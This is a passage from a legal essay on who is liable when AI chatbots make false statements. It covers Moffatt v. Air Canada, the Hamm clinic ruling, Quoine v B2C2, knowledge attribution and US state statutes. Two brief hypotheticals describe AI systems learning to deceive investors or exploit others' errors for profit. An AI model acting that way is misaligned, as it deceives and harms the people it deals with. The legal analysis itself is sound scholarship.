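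The objection is stronger when applied to all the companies that might complain. Google told Connor's outlet, the broadcaster DW, that it invests heavily to ensure that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found the overviews regularly gave incorrect information and made claims that their cited sources did not support. Both can be true, because at Google's scale even a low error rate produces many errors. Without a fault requirement, each damaging error could lead to an injunction and a bill for legal costs, however careful Google had been. Small developers may find those bills harder to bear than a large company, which can treat them as a cost of doing business.

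Overblocking is a more serious worry than impossibility. Google had to stop repeating some accusations because it could not prove them, even though customers had made similar complaints. The German burden of proof therefore makes false notices a bigger problem, because a dishonest trader could use it to remove a true warning that is hard to prove. In a search engine, at least, the customer reviews would still appear among the ordinary links.

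## Moffatt v. Air Canada and businesses whose chatbots misinform customers

A customer who spends money because a business's chatbot gave a wrong answer about refunds is in a stronger position than the Munich publishers, who had no dealings with the people who read Google's answers about them. The customer and the business are about to make a contract, and the business should know the truth because the question is about its own rules. The customer can sue for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not deceit. A traveller in British Columbia won such a claim against Air Canada in February 2024.

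### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's policy page, but under that policy Air Canada did not accept requests after the trip.

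Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are Canadian dollars). The evidence does not show whether they discussed applying for the reduction retroactively. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

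In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the dispute on written evidence for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description often wrongly attributed to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. The argument would have been just as weak if a person had given the answer, because a company is normally liable for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work.

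### The five elements

Moffatt had to prove that (1) Air Canada owed a duty of care, (2) its statement was untrue or misleading, (3) it made the statement negligently, (4) Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and (5) Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because their relationship was that of a service provider and a consumer. This is an easier case than *Hedley Byrne*, where a bank answered an enquiry from another bank's customer, because Air Canada was describing its own fares to a person about to buy one. The chatbot's statement was also plainly untrue, as the airline's policy page showed.

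The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, because the airline had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot or why customers should have to check one against the other. Those are good reasons to think that Moffatt could trust the chatbot's answer, but they do not show how careful the airline had been. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the technology lawyer Sookman (2024) suggests that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and expects later cases to concentrate on this.

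It still seems fair to infer from these facts that Air Canada was careless. An obvious question about bereavement fares is whether a traveller can apply after the trip. The airline had the correct answer on its website, and an employee could have checked the chatbot's answer against it in a few minutes. The inference would be weaker if the customer had asked something that no reasonable tester would have thought of.

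On reliance, Air Canada pointed out that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The question is closer than he suggests, because the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct information. But the answer was specific and complete, so the link looked like further detail rather than a correction.

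Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total the airline had to pay to $812.02. The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both against Moffatt. The decision gives the total cost of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the reduced outbound fare as $474.23 instead of $464.23. The correct difference is $670.88.

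The choice of comparison is also questionable. Damages for misrepresentation should put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. On that view, the loss is the price paid minus the value of the flights, and a last-minute seat that the airline sells to anyone for $695 before tax is arguably worth $695. A better justification for the award is that, if the chatbot had correctly said that travellers must apply before the trip, Moffatt would probably have done so and paid the reduced fare.

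### How much the decision counts for

*Moffatt* binds only the parties. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it, hears claims of up to $5,000, and its members do not have to follow each other's decisions. In another case, a member described an earlier decision as "not binding on me", though persuasive. A court in British Columbia is free to ignore *Moffatt*, and courts elsewhere can at most adopt its reasoning.

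That reasoning faced little opposition. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent parties, as Daly (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among academics. Another participant, Steve Hedley, thought the decision analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada also relied on its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to consider whether the tariff's terms excluded liability. A better-prepared company might do better on both the contract and the evidence that it took care.

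The chatbot may not have been an AI model. Sookman updated his commentary to say, citing a Canadian Bar Association magazine, that the airline had not used AI to develop it. Moffatt's conversation also took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee wrote the misleading sentence in advance, the case is about an ordinary website mistake and offers little guidance on what care a business should take with text that nobody wrote. The decision's answer on attribution depends less on how the chatbot worked. Kelvin Low, another of the academics, thought that Rivers must be right on this point whether the technology is "deterministic or stochastic", meaning whether or not chance affects its output.

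Few customers will take even a good claim this far, and a company could mislead thousands of people without any of them finding it worthwhile to sue. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a Swiss father who asked the chatbot of the mobile provider GoMo about using data in France. The chatbot confused two pieces of information and told him that his daughter's plan included up to three gigabytes. She used much less but was billed 44 francs. GoMo offered to cancel the charge only if she moved to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company relented after a consumer programme on Swiss radio took up the story.

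### The clinic in the Hamm case

German law partly deals with this by letting consumer associations sue over misleading commercial conduct, even if no customer has lost anything. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association. The court normally hears appeals, but a statute sends this type of claim to it directly, according to the law firm Härting.

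On 3 April 2025 someone had asked the clinic's chatbot three questions. Its answers described the two doctors as specialists in, respectively, plastic and aesthetic surgery, "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", and each ended with an offer to book an appointment. In Germany a doctor earns a specialist title (*Facharzt*) through several years of further training and an examination. Neither man had one, and two of the three titles do not exist. The clinic's website had never claimed that either man had a specialist title, though it had advertised the genuine titles of other doctors at the clinic.

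After the association's warning letter, the clinic switched the chatbot off. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" and added a filter that removed the word from answers. The clinic admitted the error but refused to sign a promise not to repeat it, so the association sued.

The clinic argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously and no person decided what any particular reply would say. The Hamm judges rejected this. German unfair-competition law defines commercial conduct broadly, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had applied a similar definition to software that assembles contracts from a user's answers without human involvement. The Hamm judges recognised that this software used passages written by people, whereas the chatbot might not, but they did not think the difference mattered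 because in both cases the company had decided to use the program and could control how it worked. Sixteen days later, LG München I took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews.

The judges' best evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot was how easily it could stop the false answers after the letter. They reasoned that this showed enough influence over the chatbot for the answers to count as the clinic's own. Using repairs as evidence in this way could discourage companies from making them promptly. Partly for that reason, American federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, although they do allow it as evidence of control if the defendant disputes control. In Germany the incentive to delay is weak, because a company that leaves the false answers in place risks further claims.

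Because the answers were the clinic's own conduct, the association did not have to prove carelessness. The judges nevertheless explained why the clinic would have lost under a test of reasonable care, which is more useful to a negligence lawyer than anything in *Moffatt*. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic knew this, since it advertised its other doctors' titles. It should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer, and it could have added the same instruction and filter before the launch. Its claim that the chatbot had been given only accurate material made no difference. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reads the judgment as placing the whole risk of hallucination on the business that uses the chatbot.

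The clinic also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The judges thought that many consumers trust a computer more than a person, and that the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted AI answers.

They left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a loaded question, because they did not think these questions were loaded. That is debatable, since the first question named the surgical title and asked whether the doctors held it, and the second asked which specialist title the doctors had, which assumes that they had one. But the third only asked whether the doctors were specialists, and the chatbot still answered yes.

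The order forbids the clinic to use the three titles for its directors, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The clinic must also pay the association €260 for the warning letter. Nobody received compensation, and a patient seeking it would need a different claim. The court gave permission for an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case note, it did so because of the new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false statements, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026. No decision from the higher court appears to have followed by early December.

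DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), another law firm's note, found no similar American decision as of June. It suggests that *Moffatt* and the Hamm case may begin a trend of courts effectively holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. Strict liability describes the results well enough, but *Moffatt* formally requires negligence, so a company that produced good evidence of testing could still win a similar case.

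### When the business has to prove its belief

Suppose a self-employed photographer in England wants to pay £3,000 to hire a hall for an exhibition, and asks the venue's chatbot whether she can cancel. It answers that she can get a full refund if she cancels at least 14 days before the event. In fact, the venue gives no refunds after booking. She books, cancels three weeks before the event, and the venue keeps her money.

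In an ordinary negligence claim she would have to show what the venue did wrong, although the evidence about its chatbot is in the venue's hands. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 reverses the burden. It applies when a person enters a contract after the other party has made a false statement to them, and loses money as a result. The party that made the statement must pay damages unless it proves that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe", up to the time of the contract, that the facts were true. The photographer only has to prove the answer, her reliance on it and her loss. (She is hiring the hall for her business. A consumer would usually have to rely on separate consumer legislation.)

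*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) shows how hard the defence can be to prove. A barge owner's manager told a customer that each barge could carry 1,600 tonnes, relying on his memory of a figure in Lloyd's Register, the standard reference book for ships. The Register was wrong, and shipping documents the manager had seen gave a much lower figure. The Court of Appeal held, by two to one, that the owners had not proved reasonable grounds for his belief. The venue is in a similar position, because its own booking terms contradicted the chatbot. It could offer test results showing that 998 of 1,000 sample answers were correct, but the photographer could ask how many of those were about refunds, and why nobody had compared the refund answers with the terms.

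The venue also has to prove that it believed the statement, which is difficult when its chatbot made the statement up. The manager knows the real policy, so she would have recognised the answer as false if she had seen it. The venue may have believed that its chatbot was generally reliable, but the Act requires belief in "the facts represented", which most naturally means the refund policy as the chatbot stated it. If courts read the words that way, the defence will almost never be available for an invented answer, however thoroughly the business tested its chatbot. The absence of any human belief, which helped OpenAI in *Walters*, counts against the business here. No English court appears to have decided the point.

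In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal held that a claimant under section 2(1) can recover the same losses as a victim of fraud, including unforeseeable losses. Judges and academics have criticised the decision, but it has not been overruled. The venue could therefore be liable for the same damages as a fraudster even if nobody there lied. A notice that chatbot answers may be wrong would not necessarily protect it, because section 3 of the Act requires a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation to be reasonable.

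### Deception without intent

If the hall were in Chicago, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could take action over the same answer. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or meant to mislead anyone, and good faith is no defence.

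The refund answer meets both conditions. It is a direct statement about money from the business being paid, and the photographer had no reason to doubt it. The venue's booking terms might not help it, because the FTC has long held that accurate fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading headline claim. The agency also protects small businesses, so it would not matter that she was booking for work.

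She cannot bring the case herself, however, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. The FTC must also think that a case is in the public interest, so it is unlikely to pursue one wrong answer to one photographer. Its investigators would want a pattern, which they could look for by asking the chatbot the same question several hundred times. Even if they found one, the venue's state of mind could affect whether customers get their money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover money for consumers. One remaining route requires the FTC to first obtain an order against the practice, and then show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". The FTC would find this much harder to show if a chatbot invented the answer than if a manager wrote it.

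The photographer would therefore do better under state law. Every state has a statute against deceptive trade practices, and most let private claimants sue, though some statutes require knowledge or intent for certain claims and some protect only consumers.

### Passing the bill to the developer

DLA Piper warns that a business may not be able to defend itself against a customer's claim by blaming the chatbot's supplier. The Hamm clinic said that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained its chatbot using only the clinic's own texts. The judges answered that German unfair-competition law makes a business responsible for the people it engages. A California statute of 2025, AB 316, similarly prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it lets defendants give evidence of other people's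 fault, so a business sued there over its chatbot can still argue that the developer should bear part of the loss.

Otherwise the deployer has to rely on its contract. It could claim that the supplier broke a promise about the product, or use an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses. Large developers' standard terms usually offer little of either. The developers typically supply the model "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate, and make the customer responsible for checking them. Sookman notes that terms of service commonly disclaim liability for hallucinations. The indemnities mostly cover claims that the model or its output infringes copyright, and rarely extend to false statements. Many contracts also require the deployer to indemnify the developer against claims arising from the deployer's own use of the model.

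A typical contract also caps the developer's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose an online travel agent pays $500 a month for a model, and its chatbot gives 2,000 customers a false answer that costs each of them as much as Moffatt lost. The agent owes them about $1.3 million. Even if it proves that the developer broke the contract, it can recover at most $6,000. English legislation allows courts to refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but it does not normally apply if Californian law governs the contract, as it often does with American developers.

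If no contract lets an English business recover the damages from the developer, the business could ask a court to order the developer to contribute. But the developer would have to be liable to the customer for the same damage, and section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act makes only the other party to the customer's contract liable. The photographer never dealt with the company that trained the model, so she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care over answers about a hall it knew nothing about.

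Larger deployers can negotiate better terms, especially with smaller firms that adapt a model for a particular business. Those firms know what customers will ask the chatbot, so they can promise measurable terms such as a maximum number of errors on an agreed set of 500 questions about refunds and prices, a deadline for correcting errors that customers report, and an indemnity with a higher limit. A developer selling the same model to thousands of businesses has less reason to accept such terms, because it doesn't control the instructions or documents that each business gives the chatbot.

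The deployer would still have to prove what went wrong. The Hamm clinic argued that nobody could tell whether the false answers came from the wording of the questions, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these. That argument did not help it against the association, and it would make suing Curia Consulting harder. A deployer that keeps a record of each conversation, the chatbot's instructions at the time and the documents it retrieved will have a better chance of showing whether the mistake came from its own material or from the supplier's work.

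## Quoine v. B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when software acts

Air Canada's chatbot described the terms of a contract that Jake Moffatt then made himself, but financial firms also use software that makes the contracts. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew about 13 trades that its program had made while nobody was watching. The case involved no false statement and no language model, but it is a rare appeal decision on whose knowledge counts when software acts.

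### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed its own buy and sell offers there so that customers could always find someone to trade with, and it made about 98% of the exchange's trades of this kind. B2C2, an English company, did the same on a smaller scale. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software.

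On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed its offers. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and the old offers ran out. On 19 April, using the few offers that remained, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

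B2C2's program normally based its price on the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few offers, and had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it would keep running. When the fallback took effect, the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, but B2C2's offers were the cheapest left, and the two customers bought about 309 ether for about 3,090 bitcoin. At the market price, that ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

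Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. The judges agreed that nothing in the terms allowed Quoine to cancel, so its main remaining argument was that a mistake had made the trades invalid.

### Why it mattered what B2C2 knew

A contract normally binds a party who was mistaken when making it, because nobody could rely on a bargain if the other side could escape by revealing a private misunderstanding. Courts make an exception when one side knew the other was mistaken. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website offered laser printers worth nearly S$4,000 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts found that the buyers knew the price was an error and refused to enforce the sales.

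Singapore law has two versions of this exception. At common law, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about one of its terms, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge. In equity, a court can set a contract aside if one side only ought to have known of the mistake, as long as it also behaved unconscionably. Quoine relied on both, but nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they happened.

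The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out that this could let a company escape the doctrine completely by trading through software. Someone who lets a program sell ether at 250 times its price finds out the next morning, when the contract already exists, whereas someone making the sale personally would know at the time that something was wrong.

### The programmer's state of mind

Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what Boonen had set it to do, so the judges worked back from its offers to his state of mind. They counted what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They included the later period because someone might discover a mistake while the software was running and leave it on to profit.

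Low and Mik had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority answered that he need not foresee the particular mistake. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept his offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. This test is easier to satisfy in one respect than the one in *Walters*, because knowledge of a type of mistake is enough, whereas *Walters* required awareness of the specific output. It is still very hard to satisfy, because the offer must be one that only a mistaken person would ever accept.

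Quoine could not meet that standard. Boonen had started with a much higher fallback price and reduced it to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and had not considered in detail what might cause them. There was no evidence that anyone at B2C2 noticed the shortage of offers before the trades. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the email was evidence only of what he knew after the trades.

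The majority also held that the two customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The programs had produced the contract prices exactly as their makers intended, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. That was enough to defeat the common-law argument, so the programmer's knowledge strictly mattered only to the argument in equity.

### Lord Mance's dissent

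Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had believed when he wrote the program, at least ten months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. In his view, any trader would have seen at once that something had broken, as Boonen did. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades.

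He limited this to equity, which would let a court refuse to undo a trade if innocent third parties had since acquired the bitcoin. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of it on other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that this prevented cancellation.

The majority replied that the traders had chosen to deal without a last look at the terms, so a court should not invent one for them. That argument is good against professional traders, who can negotiate for a right to cancel strange trades, but much weaker against a customer who asks a chatbot about refunds. Lord Mance's result also seems fairer on the facts, since B2C2 stood to keep a very large gain because Quoine had mishandled a password change.

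One could adapt Lord Mance's test to false statements by asking whether someone responsible at the company would have recognised the statement as false on reading it. A hall's manager would recognise a wrong answer about its refunds. Nobody at OpenAI would have known, without checking, that Mark Walters had not embezzled anything. The test separates the two cases quite well, but it depends only on what a person would have known. Lord Mance proposed it for undoing a contract, where B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. A finding of fraud marks the defendant as dishonest and can bring much heavier damages, so it is reasonable to require that somebody was actually dishonest. English law also lets people who entered a contract because of a false statement ask to undo it even if the speaker was innocent, so some claimants would not need the test.

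### A program that nobody told what to charge

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, particularly for an artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) commented after the trial that the arguments might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set the price limits itself.

The majority's emphasis on determinism does little to explain why the programmer rule worked in *Quoine*. It worked because Boonen had typed in the price. Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model by making it always pick the most likely next fragment of text. The model then gives much the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, but the engineers still cannot tell what that answer will be without running the model.

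Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on years of trading records and rewarded it for profit. A few of the largest profits in those records came from nights when an exchange had failed and its software bought at any price. The model learns to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever few other offers are available. Its offers exploit other people's errors, as Quoine accused Boonen of doing. But because nobody at B2C2 chose the price or knows why the model asks for it, B2C2 has no relevant knowledge under the majority's rule.

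That would change if an analyst at B2C2 studied the test results, saw where the profits came from and left the model running, because the majority counted what the people running a program learn before the contract. A chatbot's developer could also acquire knowledge from a test report or a complaint, but then the programmer rule adds little to the arguments in *Walters* and *Starbuck* about how specific the knowledge must be. The rule is most useful when somebody specified the falsehood. If a car dealer knows that a car on his site has been in a crash but instructs his chatbot to tell every customer that none has, a court can treat the chatbot's answer as his lie.

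It may also be hard to say who the programmer is. At an AI developer, one team selects the training text, another designs the training, and contractors rate sample answers. The deployer then adds instructions and documents. All of them influence what the chatbot tells a customer, and quite possibly none of them has thought about the subject.

### Why a chatbot is not an agent

The law usually attributes knowledge to companies through agency, a relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, a principal counts as having notice of a fact if the agent knows it or has reason to know it, and the fact is material to the agent's duties. If a car salesman knows that a car has been in a crash, the law therefore treats his dealership as knowing it too.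 A chatbot that deals with customers can seem comparable to the salesman.

The *Restatement* does not allow this. It defines an agent as a person, either a human being or an entity that can hold rights and owe obligations, and its commentary adds that a computer program cannot be an agent. It treats programs as tools of the people who use them. A tool can make its owner responsible for a statement. If a greengrocer's scale reads 10% too high, he misstates the weight of every bag of apples he weighs on it. But the scale has no knowledge to pass on to him, so he is dishonest only if he knows or suspects the scale is wrong.

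This helps to explain why the courts in the Air Canada, Hamm and Munich cases found it fairly easy to attribute an AI's words to a company. None of those claims required proof that the company knew the words were false. Similarly, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs it calls "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of it. The Act binds the programs' users to the contract without deeming them to know anything about it.

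A legislature could let software count as an agent, but courts would still have to decide what the software knew and adapt rules that assume human motives. For example, a principal generally does not acquire the knowledge of an agent who is acting against the principal, such as a salesman who hides a crash because he has stolen the money for the repairs. It is hard to say when a chatbot would be acting against its deployer, because one that invents a discount that pleases a customer costs the deployer money without stealing from it.

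### The deployer's knowledge and the rule in Meridian

A court could ignore the software and ask what the deployer knew. This works best when the statement is about the deployer's own business, since Air Canada, for example, knew its own refund policy, but it works badly when a general chatbot accuses a stranger. Even when the statement is about the deployer's business, the employees who know the truth may not know what the chatbot is telling customers, and courts disagree about whether they may combine different employees' knowledge.

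The leading English authority on attributing knowledge to companies gives judges some flexibility. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers used funds their company controlled to buy a large stake in a listed New Zealand company. A New Zealand statute required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Meridian's board did not know about the stake, but the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the chief investment officer's knowledge counted as the company's.

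Lord Hoffmann explained that the general rules for attributing acts and knowledge to a company, such as those in its constitution and in the law of agency, do not always suit a particular law. A court must then ask whose act or knowledge that law was meant to count as the company's. He reasoned that if only the board's knowledge had counted, boards would have benefited under the statute from monitoring their investment managers as little as possible.

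His concern about inattention applies even more strongly to a company that replaces its investment managers with software. A court could use his method to count the knowledge of the employee who runs a chatbot, even if the directors have never used the chatbot. Courts have less room to do this in American defamation cases, because the bring-home requirement already limits whose knowledge counts.

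But Lord Hoffmann was choosing among people, at least one of whom knew the facts. If a program had bought the shares without anyone knowing, there would have been no one whose knowledge could be attributed to Meridian. The disclosure statute might still have applied, because it also covered companies that ought to have known, but liability in deceit cannot rest on what a company ought to have known. *Meridian* therefore helps a claimant only if they can find an employee who knew the facts, though it can be one whose knowledge would not ordinarily count as the company's.

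### Diamantis's extended corporate mind

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis tried to fill this gap in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He argued that companies would escape liability more often as they moved decisions from employees to algorithms. To prevent this, he proposed that the law sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

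Diamantis borrowed the idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In a 1998 article they imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down anything he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as someone with a good memory does before recalling it, because the notebook serves as his memory. Diamantis extended this to companies. If a bank's software makes the loan decisions that employees used to make, the software is doing part of the bank's thinking.

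Under the theory, B2C2 would count as knowing that the exchange in *Quoine* was running out of offers, because B2C2's software had data showing this. It is less clear that B2C2 would count as knowing its customers were mistaken, because the software held no information about why anyone was buying. A court would need a way to decide which facts count as known when a system has only data from which a person could infer them.

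The analogy with Otto is also weaker for a company's entire data store. Otto wrote the entries himself, consults them constantly and trusts them without question. A large company holds millions of documents that no employee or program has used to decide anything, and some contradict others. If all of them count as knowledge, the company could know both that a man is a convicted criminal and that he is not. The theory is more convincing if it covers only information that a system used to produce the decision or statement in dispute.

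American defamation law is a further obstacle, because a judge who treated information on a company's servers as the company's knowledge would have to explain why a digital archive is different from the newspaper's files in *Sullivan*, which did not prove actual malice. Diamantis could reply that nobody at the newspaper had checked the files, whereas the company's own system produces the chatbot's answer. That argument might work for a document the system had just retrieved, but it is less persuasive for a sentence somewhere in a model's training text. American courts would have more freedom in fraud cases, where the constitutional actual malice rule does not apply.

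### The Law Commission's investor example

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, gives a hypothetical example of the problem in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products, and nobody checks what it sends.

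The paper tests this against section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain financial agreements. Even assuming the company made the statements, the Commission thinks it may be hard to show that the company knew about them, since no employee had read them.

Prosecutors could instead try to prove recklessness, which here means being aware of a risk that the statements were false and unreasonably taking it. The Commission thinks this might also fail if the company had not foreseen the risk, or had reasonably thought it very small after looking at how the system was developed and trained. The point about foresight seems too generous to the company. By 2025 it was common knowledge that language models can generate false statements, and a company that let one write to investors unsupervised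 would struggle to claim it had never considered the possibility. A better defence is that the company reasonably thought the risk was very small. If extensive tests had found no false statements, it might have been reasonable to use the system, but a company that ran no tests could not make that argument.

The result might differ in a civil claim for deceit, because under *Derry v Peek* a statement made without belief in its truth is fraudulent. The investors could argue that nobody at the company believed statements that nobody had read. The company could reply that its managers believed whatever statements a well-tested system produced for investors, much as a director believes the figures in accounts he has not personally checked. That reply would be more plausible if the company had tested the system.

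The Law Commission proposes no reforms. It observes that the law already leaves some harms without a remedy, so a gap in liability is not necessarily a defect. It ends the paper by considering whether AI systems should have legal personality, which it calls a potentially radical option, and suggests that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify it.

### California, Utah and Texas

Some American states have passed laws on whether a company can blame its AI. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), which might seem to solve the problem of knowledge. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow.

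AB 316 is narrow because a defence matters only if the claimant has a case to answer. A claimant in fraud has to prove scienter, so a developer that says "none of our employees knew this was false" is denying part of the claimant's case, which AB 316 does not prevent. If Walters had sued in California under AB 316, OpenAI could still have argued that he had no evidence of actual malice.

A claimant might reply that this is the forbidden defence in different words, since the employees lacked knowledge only because the AI acted by itself. But the statute refers to what caused the harm and does not mention what anyone knew. California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, supports this reading by describing the bill's purpose as simplifying causation. The concern was that a company might argue that its AI's behaviour was an independent event that broke the chain between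 the company's conduct and the harm. The analysis acknowledges that no court had tested this argument, and that companies had more often relied on other points, including a claimant's failure to prove the elements of the claim.

The analysis illustrates the rule with a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money. A car using the software accelerates towards a closed road and injures a pedestrian. The company cannot avoid liability by blaming the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the testing or design was careless. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability and careful design. That objection is hard to maintain because the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability and causation.

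Legislators knew that causation was only part of the problem. An earlier analysis, *AB 316* (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that courts might struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthiness to autonomous systems. The law they passed leaves courts to work out blameworthiness.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 deals more directly with false statements. A company accused of breaking the consumer-protection laws that a state agency enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement. This would defeat the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own words. But the agency must still show that the statement was unlawful, and under Utah's main consumer statute many practices are deceptive only if the supplier acts knowingly or intentionally. For those practices, Utah leaves the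 same gap as California. The Act also allows a person to be convicted of an offence they commit with the help of generative AI or intentionally cause the AI to commit, so prosecutors must still prove that a person is guilty.

Texas made intent more important in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026. The Act prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. Showing that a system affects one group more than another is not enough to prove discrimination under the Act. It contains no general ban on false statements, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The Act also protects a company that discovers a violation through its own adversarial testing. A developer whose chatbot accidentally invents a criminal record is unlikely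 to be liable under the Act, although ordinary defamation law still applies in Texas.

California and Utah stop companies from defending themselves by saying the AI acted on its own, while Texas requires a bad purpose before its new prohibitions apply. These differences are smaller than they look, because none of the three states specifies whose knowledge counts when a claim requires knowledge and no employee had it.

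### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

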